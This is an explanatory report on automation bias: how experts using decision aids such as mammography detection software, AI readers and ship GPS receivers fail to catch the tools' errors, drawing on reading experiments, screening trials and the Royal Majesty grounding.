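# Which Decision Aids Kept Experts Able to Catch the Tool's Errors, and Why

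## What does it mean for an expert to catch a tool's error, and how is it measured?

A decision aid is a tool that gives an expert a finding, a value or a recommendation while the expert stays responsible for the decision. For example, computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on a medical image, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A satellite receiver gives a ship's officer a position. Accounting software gives an auditor totals. Finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces to compute forces, gives a structural engineer the stresses in a beam. More recently, doctors, lawyers and programmers have begun to use answers and drafts from language models in much the same way.

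All of these tools make mistakes, and a common reason for leaving an expert in charge is that the expert will notice them. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s came to doubt this, because they worried that a good tool could raise a person's average accuracy while making them worse at spotting the tool's errors. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in radiology, prescribing and dermatology.

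### The terms

Error detection is the expert's ability to notice that the tool's output is wrong and to act accordingly. For example, a pharmacist detects an error if they see that a dosing program has suggested ten times the usual dose and change it, but not if they feel uneasy and dispense the dose anyway.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, as when a doctor stops looking up drug interactions, assuming the software would have raised an alert. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error means missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error means following the tool's wrong advice, as when a pilot responds to a warning by shutting down a healthy engine,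 although the gauges show it running normally.

Complacency means checking a tool less often than its real error rate warrants. A navigator who compares the receiver with a landmark once a day is complacent if the receiver drifts every few hours, but may not be if it is nearly perfect. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, so it is not simply laziness.

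An independent check compares a tool's output with evidence the tool did not produce or process, such as a compass bearing on a lighthouse. Running the same program twice is not an independent check.

Skill erosion is the loss, over months or years, of the ability to do or judge the task without the tool. For example, an engineer may no longer be able to estimate by hand whether a computed deflection is plausible. Automation bias can appear sooner, even on the first day, because the expert searches less while the tool is on. Skill erosion shows when someone switches the tool off, but it presumably also makes errors harder to catch with the tool on, since it is hard to judge an answer to a problem one could not have approached alone.

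The two losses need different tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats them separately and gives an example from colonoscopy. In a randomized trial, detection software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a different study, doctors' unassisted rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the software became routine. The second result comes from a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than the software may explain it. But a trial that measured doctors only with the software running could not have detected the drop.

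### Why average accuracy hides the loss

An average mixes the many cases where the tool is right with the few where it is wrong. For example, in an experiment by Skitka, 80 undergraduates operated a simplified flight simulator, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

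The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68.

The published averages show where those five points came from. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, aided students got about 11 more right. On the 12 that it mishandled, they got about six fewer right (5.6 against 11.8). At those rates, the aid would have stopped raising the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. It failed on only 12 in 100, so the overall score rose despite the students' losses on those events. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, and still did not check it enough. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide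 to error detection.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 120 senior medical students, whose scenarios each contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed it in 77.8%, although they could open a drug reference with one click and had been told to use it. If the software were right nine times in ten, students would miss about 15% of the dangerous prescriptions, less than a third of the unaided figure. A hospital that tracked only the average would correctly call the software a success, but it would not learn that students did far worse than with no software in the one scenario in ten where the software was wrong.

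### The right comparison

To see the loss, researchers have to compare aided with unaided performance on the cases the tool gets wrong, because those cases tend to be hard for people too. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared two groups of British film readers who judged the same set of breast X-rays, one with the software's marks and one without. Even the unaided group recalled 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly but only 46% of those on films it had left unmarked. The aided group recalled 21% of the cancers on the unmarked films, and the fair comparison is with that 46%. Using the unaided readers' overall rate of 68% instead would have attributed to the software some misses that happened because the cancers were hard to see.

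*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for experiments in which people answer, see advice and answer again. Among cases where the advice is wrong, B is the share people get right before seeing it, C is the share they get right afterwards, and the effect of the advice is C − B. Liu reanalysed data from 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology and found that B was 51.0% and C was 43.9%, a loss of about seven percentage points. Among 244 non-experts judging art, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. Looking only at C would exaggerate the harm done by the advice, because the dermatology participants got only 51.0% of these cases right before they saw it.

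In this design, people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so researchers can detect when they abandon a right answer, but not whether they would have searched less had the tool's output been on the screen from the start. Skipped searching is a likely source of omission errors. To detect it, researchers need the same cases judged with and without the tool, as in the flight, prescribing and mammography experiments.

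Most recent work on AI advice still uses the answer-twice design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used it. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or novices, so they provide limited evidence about experts. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, which does not separate good reliance from bad.

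The more refined scoring also misses some cases in which the expert fails to catch the tool's error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes. A person who starts out right either resists wrong advice or gives in to it, and a person who starts out wrong either accepts correct advice or refuses it. The paper excludes cases where the person and the tool agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool. That is reasonable for a study of reliance, but it also excludes the cases in which both are wrong, such as patients sent home from a screening clinic with an undetected cancer.

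Experts can do well on a tool's errors simply by ignoring the tool, so any measure of error detection has to come with a measure of performance on the cases the tool gets right. In the art data that Liu analysed, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was correct (correlation −0.42). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise concludes that, in tests of AI use, catching errors counts only if people also leave correct output alone.

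### A worked example of joint misses

If a radiologist working alone finds the cancer in 80 of 100 women with breast cancer, her sensitivity, the share of real cases found, is 80%. If she then uses software that marks 90 of the 100 cancers, and she accepts every correct mark, she can miss only the ten that the software left unmarked. She will miss two of those if she searches as carefully as before and finds 80% of them, but six if the absence of a mark reassures her and she finds only 40%.

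The expert now catches only four of the ten cancers the tool misses, half as many as before, so six go undetected instead of two. That is still far fewer than the 20 she would miss working alone. Even if she stopped searching and relied entirely on the tool, only ten would be missed.

A weaker tool leaves much less room for her own detection rate to fall. If the software finds 70 of 100 cancers, the other 30 depend on her own search. She misses six of them if she detects 80%, and 18 if she detects 40%, which is barely fewer than she would miss with no software.

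| Cancers the software marks | Share of the unmarked cancers the reader finds | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 20 |
| 90 | 80% | 2 |
| 90 | 40% | 6 |
| 90 | 0% | 10 |
| 70 | 80% | 6 |
| 70 | 40% | 18 |
| 70 | 20% | 24 |

The losses are the number of unmarked cancers multiplied by the share the reader misses. With the 70% tool, the software does net harm if she finds fewer than a third of the cancers it missed. The figure of six appears twice because an attentive reader with the poor tool does exactly as well as an inattentive reader with the good one. Keeping her searching helps as much here as raising the software's sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

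The example favors the software by assuming that the reader accepts every correct mark. Real readers do not, because they cannot tell which marks are correct, and the program that Alberdi and colleagues studied placed about two marks on every case in an earlier evaluation. Their aided readers recalled 81% of the correctly marked cancers. At that rate, the reader in the example would miss 17 of the 90 marked cancers as well as the six unmarked ones, for a total of 23, which is more than the reader would miss working alone. The 81% comes from only ten cancers, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how much the example depends on that assumption. The example also leaves out specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly passed. A tool can help readers find more cancers and still lead them to send many healthy women for needless tests.

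On the other hand, the example probably exaggerates the harm from reassurance. It assumes that the reader alone would find 80% of the cancers the software misses, but these tend to be the hard ones. At the detection rates from the mammography experiment, 46% alone and 21% with the software, she would miss about five of the ten unmarked cancers alone and about eight with the software, a difference of between two and three instead of four.

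### What weakens the evidence

Good tools fail rarely, so measuring how often experts catch their errors in ordinary work takes a great many cases. Robert Nishikawa, a radiology researcher at the University of Chicago, told a 2011 congress that about five in every 1,000 screened women have breast cancer, the news site AuntMinnie reported. Software with 90% sensitivity would miss one cancer per 2,000 women, so researchers would need 200,000 screenings to observe how radiologists handle 100 misses. Researchers therefore build test sets with a far higher rate of tool errors than any clinic would see.

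In the test set used by Alberdi and colleagues, the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third, and nobody told them that the miss rate had changed. Their trust was therefore based on the lower rate, and the measured harm may be larger than it would be in a clinic. The researchers recruited the unaided group later, to explain the surprising first results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Six of the cancers were also probably invisible on the films. Excluding them raised both groups' scores on the blank films, but a gap remained, with 33% for readers using the software and 54% for those without it.

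Experts' measured success at catching errors can depend greatly on how long they have had to learn the tool's error rate. In chess data that Liu reanalysed, the share of good advice dropped from 80% to 20% partway through. Players' success fell from about 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the five after that, an improvement that a shorter experiment would have missed.

Nishikawa's own criticism is that radiologists may read differently when they know what is being measured. In many studies, they read an image, record a decision, look at the software's marks and decide again. Because they know the marks are coming, they may rush the first reading, which makes the software seem more useful than it is. Or they may read with unusual care, because colleagues will see the results and they don't want to look worse than the software. Nishikawa could not tell from the published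 work which bias was present. He praised a study by Gilbert and colleagues that withheld the marks on a small fraction of cases so that readers could not count on a second chance, though he thought this might make them unusually careful.

Counting cancers detected before and after a clinic buys the software avoids the artificial setting, but the count may change only temporarily even if radiologists keep missing more or fewer cancers. In Nishikawa's illustration, 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them and find those 20 the following year, so they detect 100 a year. Software that halves the misses raises the count to 110 for one year, after which it returns to 100 because fewer old cancers remain to be found. Similarly, if reliance on the software made radiologists miss more cancers, the count would dip for a year and recover, while women would continue to be diagnosed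 later.

There is also no simple way to correct for the difference between test and clinic. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers slipped into their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in a test session, which suggests that tests overstate vigilance. But the nine radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) performed better overall in the clinic than in the laboratory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found no significant loss of vigilance over as many as 200 women's mammograms in a row, contrary to predictions from laboratory psychology.

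Differences between groups are safer to generalize than absolute rates. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* applies this reasoning to its own results, arguing that the extra cancers may have made every reader more alert, but equally so in all arms of the study. This protects the comparison only if alertness does not affect how much readers rely on the tool, and it may well affect that.

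Outside medicine, much of the evidence comes from accident reports, which have a different bias. A ship that runs aground on a false position gets an inquiry, but a navigator who glances at the depth sounder, distrusts the receiver and alters course may not even make a note of it. If officers caught 95 position errors out of 100 and the other five ended in groundings, the archive would hold five failures and perhaps no successes. The reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed and that did no damage. Inquiries can establish in detail how an expert overlooked a wrong output, often better than any experiment, but they don't show how often this happens.

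## What happened when mammogram readers were given computer prompts?

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection system for screening mammograms, which were then on film. The machine scanned each film with a laser, searched the digital copy for suspicious areas and displayed it with markers, usually called prompts, on those areas. The radiologist read the film as usual before seeing the prompts, then looked again at the marked areas on the film. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, studies showed that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88.

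The order of these steps was part of the approval. The device's entry in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes the marks as an aid that radiologists use after the initial reading to reduce oversights. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a technical review, adds that a radiologist must not disregard a suspicious finding because the software did not mark it. If readers follow both rules, the software cannot make them miss anything, because they have already judged every spot on the film and the marks can only add to their findings. The device's labelling stated that correct use did not increase the potential for missed lesions. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes that statement and presents results that appear to contradict it.

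### Reading tests

The most detailed evidence comes from a British trial and the studies that grew out of it. Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers judge mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with prompts and once without. Average sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly, but Alberdi and colleagues looked at the individual decisions and found that readers judged the same case differently in the two conditions about 28% of the time. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without prompts were more likely to clear her with them. Some of that would happen on any second look, because the woman was in fact healthy, but Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers were taking the absence of prompts as reassurance, a use the designers had not foreseen.

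Their follow-up experiment, in which the software missed 20 of 30 cancers, supported the suspicion. The 20 readers with prompts recalled 52% of the cancers, while 19 other readers without prompts recalled 68%. The gap was widest on films the software left unmarked, but misplaced marks also misled readers. When the software marked only areas away from the cancer, readers with prompts recalled 53% and those without recalled 66%. On unmarked films from healthy women, the readers with prompts did better, correctly passing 94% compared with 88%. The absence of marks seems to have made readers less willing to recall a woman, whether or not she had cancer.

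These readers were told to look at the films first, but they recorded their findings on the same printout that carried the prompts, so they could have looked at the prompts early without anyone knowing. They also failed to notice how often the software was wrong. The new set had nine cancers on blank films, compared with only one or two in each of the original trial's sets of 60 cases. Yet five of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards rated the prompts as more useful than in the trial, because they had seen fewer distracting ones.

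Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. A reader who sees no prompts may stop searching too soon and never notice the tumour. Or the reader may notice it, hesitate, and decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Reading the film before seeing the prompts protects only against stopping too soon. A radiologist who has searched the whole film can still dismiss a doubtful shadow when no prompt appears, and only the rule against dropping unmarked findings forbids that.

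Stephen Taplin and colleagues had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart. According to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers the software failed to mark when reading on their own and 30.1% when using the software. For marked cancers, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%. The missing marks did harm here too, and the correct marks brought almost no benefit. The drop for unmarked cancers was only seven percentage points, compared with 25 in the British experiment, but it deserves more weight because the study compared the same radiologists with and without the software instead of two different groups.

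### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the 50-reader trial to see whether help for some readers had cancelled out harm to others. They gave each cancer a difficulty *d*, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They gave each reader a discriminating ability *s*, calculated from the same unprompted readings:

*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then fitted two statistical models of the chance that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*, one without prompts and one with them. They estimated the software's effect as the difference between the two chances.

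When readers and cancers were grouped based on the models, the raw data showed that prompts had opposite effects. The 44 less discriminating readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, or about one extra cancer in 60. The six most discriminating readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers, falling from 40% to about 26%, which was no better than the 29% the other readers had found without prompts.

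One likely reason is that the software often missed the same cancers as people did, and a second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Relying on it could do the most harm to the best readers' performance, because they were finding difficult cancers that many of their colleagues, and usually the software, missed.

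This finding is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they set the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effect changed direction. The loss was about 13 decisions out of 89. Readers selected for excellent unprompted performance will also tend to do somewhat worse on any other reading, by chance alone. The researchers think this mattered little because readers' ability scores didn't correlate significantly with their sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). They also found no significant effect when they analysed the cancers the software had marked correctly separately from those it had not. The trial therefore doesn't establish that missing marks caused the best readers' losses.

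### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Readers can also err by rejecting the software's correct marks. In a study by Nishikawa's group, eight radiologists graded 300 cases, looked at the software's marks and graded the cases again. They dismissed 70% of the correct marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. They had already detected 58% of the cancers before seeing any marks, so the 70% presumably covers only marks on cancers they had missed. After seeing the marks, they detected only 64%. They were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in two X-ray views but the software had marked it in only one.

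The set contained 69 cancers and about 600 false marks, most of which the radiologists correctly ignored. With the software, they would have recalled 85 of the 234 healthy women, compared with 76 without it. Useful marks are much rarer in a clinic. Suppose five women in 1,000 have cancer, the radiologist finds four of them without the software, and the software places two marks on each woman's films. Of about 2,000 marks, perhaps one or two will point to the cancer she missed. A radiologist in that position learns to dismiss marks quickly, and she is nearly always right.

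### The software in everyday clinics

By 2011, American radiologists were using computer-aided detection on almost three quarters of screening mammograms, partly because insurers paid for its use. That year, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 1.6 million mammograms from ordinary practice at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2006. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that detection went from 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the software to 3.2 after it, while the false-positive rate typically rose from 8% to 9%. The cancers were on average no smaller or less advanced than before, which suggests that radiologists were not finding them earlier.

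The detection rate may have been lower because there were fewer cancers to find, so it does not prove that the software made radiologists miss more of them. Sensitivity, which also counts cancers diagnosed in the year after a clear mammogram, did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. These overall figures could still hide a loss on the cancers that the software missed. But they do not show the improvement from 80 to 88 cancers found in every 100 that accompanied the device's approval.

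Fenton suggested that doctors in daily practice might use the software less carefully than those in studies. In an editorial on the results, the statistician Donald Berry wrote that the marks comfort the reader, "even though the comfort may be misplaced."

### Current AI

Modern AI systems for mammography learn from large collections of images and can attach a suspicion score to each area they mark, but they have not removed the problem. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that incorrect AI advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

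A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 examined the AI's misses and false alarms separately. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the study, describes ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes, and judged the same cases again with AI six weeks later. The researchers chose a set in which the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

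On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% when readers worked alone to 39% when they used the AI, or from ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. But on the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers made better decisions with a wrong mark on the screen than with no AI.

A case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests an explanation for that odd result. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a healthy woman's mammogram when they read it without the AI. Only two did so with the AI, although it displayed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have persuaded readers that the prompted areas were probably harmless. Readers may also have dropped their own suspicions about areas the AI had left unmarked. If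 so, the same habit could have produced both results by making readers recall fewer women, which would help the healthy women and harm those whose cancers the AI had missed.

The eye-tracking data only partly support the researchers' view, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that readers overlooked lesions because they searched less. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a fall of about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. An average over the whole image could hide one crucial spot that nobody looked at, but it seems likely that readers sometimes looked at a tumour and dismissed it, as Alberdi and colleagues had suspected two decades earlier.

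The readers had little experience with AI, and more experience could change the result in either direction. They might learn where the AI tends to fail, or they might trust it more after months of good results. The study also used only one company's product. All the readers read the cases without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading.

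*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The paper calls this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI has marked the right areas. But a cancer that the AI misses is in the part of the breast that radiologists now look at less.

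### Why a missing mark does more harm than a false alarm

A radiologist can easily check a false alarm because the prompt marks where to look. She examines the spot, compares it with the other view or the other breast, and decides. Her check is independent of the software because the evidence is in the image itself. When the software marks nothing, she has to search the whole film again to check it. That is the work the software seemed to have saved her, and nothing on the screen reminds her to do it.

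She also gets much more practice with false alarms, which come up all day. A cancer that both she and the software missed may not be found for a year or more, and she may never hear about it.

It can be reasonable to trust a film that the software leaves blank. Suppose that older software leaves no marks on the films of 30% of healthy women but only 8% of women with cancer, and that five women in 1,000 have cancer. A woman whose films are marked then has about a 6.6 in 1,000 chance of having cancer, barely above average, while a woman whose films are blank has about a 1.3 in 1,000 chance. This would explain how readers can dismiss most marks and yet rely on their absence. Alberdi and colleagues also note that the absence of prompts may often be more informative than their presence.

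The absence of a prompt is least reassuring in difficult cases, where a radiologist most wants reassurance. In the 50-reader trial, the software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. If the software marks nothing on a film, that is fairly good evidence that she has not overlooked something obvious, but poor evidence about a faint shadow that she has already noticed and cannot interpret, so she would be wrong to judge that shadow by the software's overall reliability.

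Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They add that the number of prompts should not rise, because reading time increased from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 with four or more. These aims conflict for any given algorithm, since marking more cancers also means marking more healthy tissue. Software in the 1990s marked so much that radiologists stopped taking its correct marks seriously. A more accurate algorithm could meet both aims, but its misses would be rarer, and radiologists would have even less reason to expect them.

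### What screening trials show

Results for readers working with AI are considerably more encouraging. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the eye-tracking study, *Radiology* published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate toward that of breast specialists.

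The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and gave radiologists decision support while they read. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

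*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Interval cancers are the most relevant measure of missed cancers. Doctors diagnose them after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive with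 AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial also found that sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some might never have caused harm. However, the position paper reports that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit.

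These are the results that matter to a woman deciding whether to attend screening or a health service deciding whether to buy the software. If the AI's misses had made radiologists much less effective overall, interval cancers should have increased, and they did not. But MASAI does not show how well radiologists caught the AI's misses, because it did not measure what the same radiologists would have found in the low-scoring examinations without the AI's output. The groups also differed in how many people read each examination, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the scores and marks on a single reader.

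The overall gain could hide a substantial loss. Suppose that one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the AI scores as low risk, and that the low score cuts a radiologist's chance of finding it from 50% to 25%, a drop similar to those in the reading tests. Among the 53,000 women in the AI group, radiologists would then miss about 13 cancers they would otherwise have found, and those women would be diagnosed later. The trial would still look like a clear success, because screening detected about 74 more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group.

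The AI does miss cancers of this kind. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian screening data to test the version that MASAI used, which gave its highest score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the others would each have gone to a single radiologist. Some were probably invisible on the earlier mammogram, so no reader could have caught them. Catching the rest would have depended on whether that radiologist searched as carefully, and trusted her own suspicions as much, as she would have without the AI.

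The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem by having two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so a missing mark could not have reassured them during that reading. A high AI score could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

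## What happened to navigators who were given a computed position?

A radiologist can check a computer's mark against the film. Navigators near a coast once had a similar check in their usual method of finding their position, but many stopped using it when satellite receivers began computing the position for them.

### The three-bearing fix

To find a ship's position near land, an officer takes the bearing, or compass direction, of a landmark such as a lighthouse and draws a line on the chart through the landmark in that direction. The ship must be somewhere on the line. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship should be where the two cross. But two lines will usually cross even if the officer has misread the compass or mistaken one lighthouse for another, so navigators add a third. If all three bearings are exact, the lines meet at a point. In practice they form a small triangle,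 and its size shows how far the measurements disagree. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied navigation teams on US Navy ships, describes the method in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

An error of one degree in a bearing moves its line sideways by about a sixtieth of the distance to the landmark, or roughly 160 metres at five nautical miles. At that range a triangle a few hundred metres across is normal, but one a mile wide means something is badly wrong. The officer can see this without extra work, because finding the position produces the triangle.

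The bearing lines can still meet at a single point in the wrong place if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle and the compass is off by the same amount for each bearing.

A satellite receiver gives a position as a single point, with a latitude and a longitude. The point is usually more accurate than a fix drawn by hand, but a navigator cannot tell from the point alone whether it is wrong.

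### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the voyage from the officers' testimony and the ship's automatic records.

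The ship had two separate position receivers, one using GPS, the American satellite system, and the other using Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters on land. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found nothing wrong. Half an hour into the voyage he compared the two positions, and they agreed to within about a mile.

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose at its connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and estimated the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The satellite signal came back briefly, then failed for good about 20 minutes after the first interruption. Dead reckoning on this ship did not account for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship toward the shoals. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the ship drifted off it at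 an average of about half a knot.

The receiver did give some warning. It chirped for one second, and its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no satellite solution. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm it could operate. All the officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them during their watches.

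The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, assumed that any connected equipment would read that marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting.

The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which would sound if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from a dead-reckoning position that the autopilot calculated itself. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost perfectly for the next 33 hours. The officers had come to rely on this alarm. During earlier, shorter losses of the satellite signal, it had usually gone off, and the map on the radar screen had jumped about, but neither happened this time.

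The officers' own routine failed for a similar reason. The captain required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the paper chart matched the electronic map, and the NTSB concluded that the plotting did nothing to verify the GPS data. The company's rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make one, so an officer could follow both rules without learning that the receiver was wrong.

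The officers could have checked the position independently with very little effort, because the Loran-C receiver was also in the chart room where they did their plotting. If the ship drifted steadily, the two positions would have been two miles apart about four hours after the cable failed. The navigator considered a difference of up to one mile normal near Bermuda, and he expected the positions to agree to within 500 metres closer to the American coast.

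The second officer testified that he did not check GPS against Loran-C because he considered Loran-C a backup in case GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the true gap by then was probably about 14 miles and the Loran-C receiver showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

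### The last four hours

As the ship approached land, the officers met a good deal of evidence that had not come through the GPS receiver.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target where the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes should have been | The chief officer took it for that buoy without seeing it |
| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights, to port | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing |
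| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| The hour before the grounding at 22:25 | Water shallow enough to trigger the depth alarm at its usual setting | The alarm was at 0 metres and stayed silent |

The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the shipping lanes. By coincidence, it appeared at about the time, bearing and distance the chief officer expected for the first buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he later said he had not thought it necessary to confirm what it was, because the GPS and radar displays showed the ship on course. The buoy seemed to confirm the false GPS position, but he had used that position to identify it. The sighting was therefore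 not an independent check, even though the radar worked independently of the GPS receiver.

The mistake also made the master's supervision ineffective. He asked about the first buoy three times, and the chief officer finally told him that the ship had passed it. The chief officer said he had detected the buoy on radar but did not mention that he had been unable to see it. When the second officer later reported the second buoy too, the master took the two reports as a reason not to check the GPS or Loran-C himself. The second officer explained his false report by saying that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

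The red lights were on Nantucket's radio towers, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and not normally visible from them. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to six. The 12-mile setting would have shown him the island, as it showed the master when he ran to the bridge minutes before the grounding.

The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound with less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they turned it down to 0 to stop it sounding continuously, and nobody turned it back up after the ship left Bermuda. The NTSB estimated that an alarm set to 3 metres might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. A depth alarm would have interrupted even an officer who trusted the map completely, while the lights and the missing buoy could help only if the officer was willing to doubt it.

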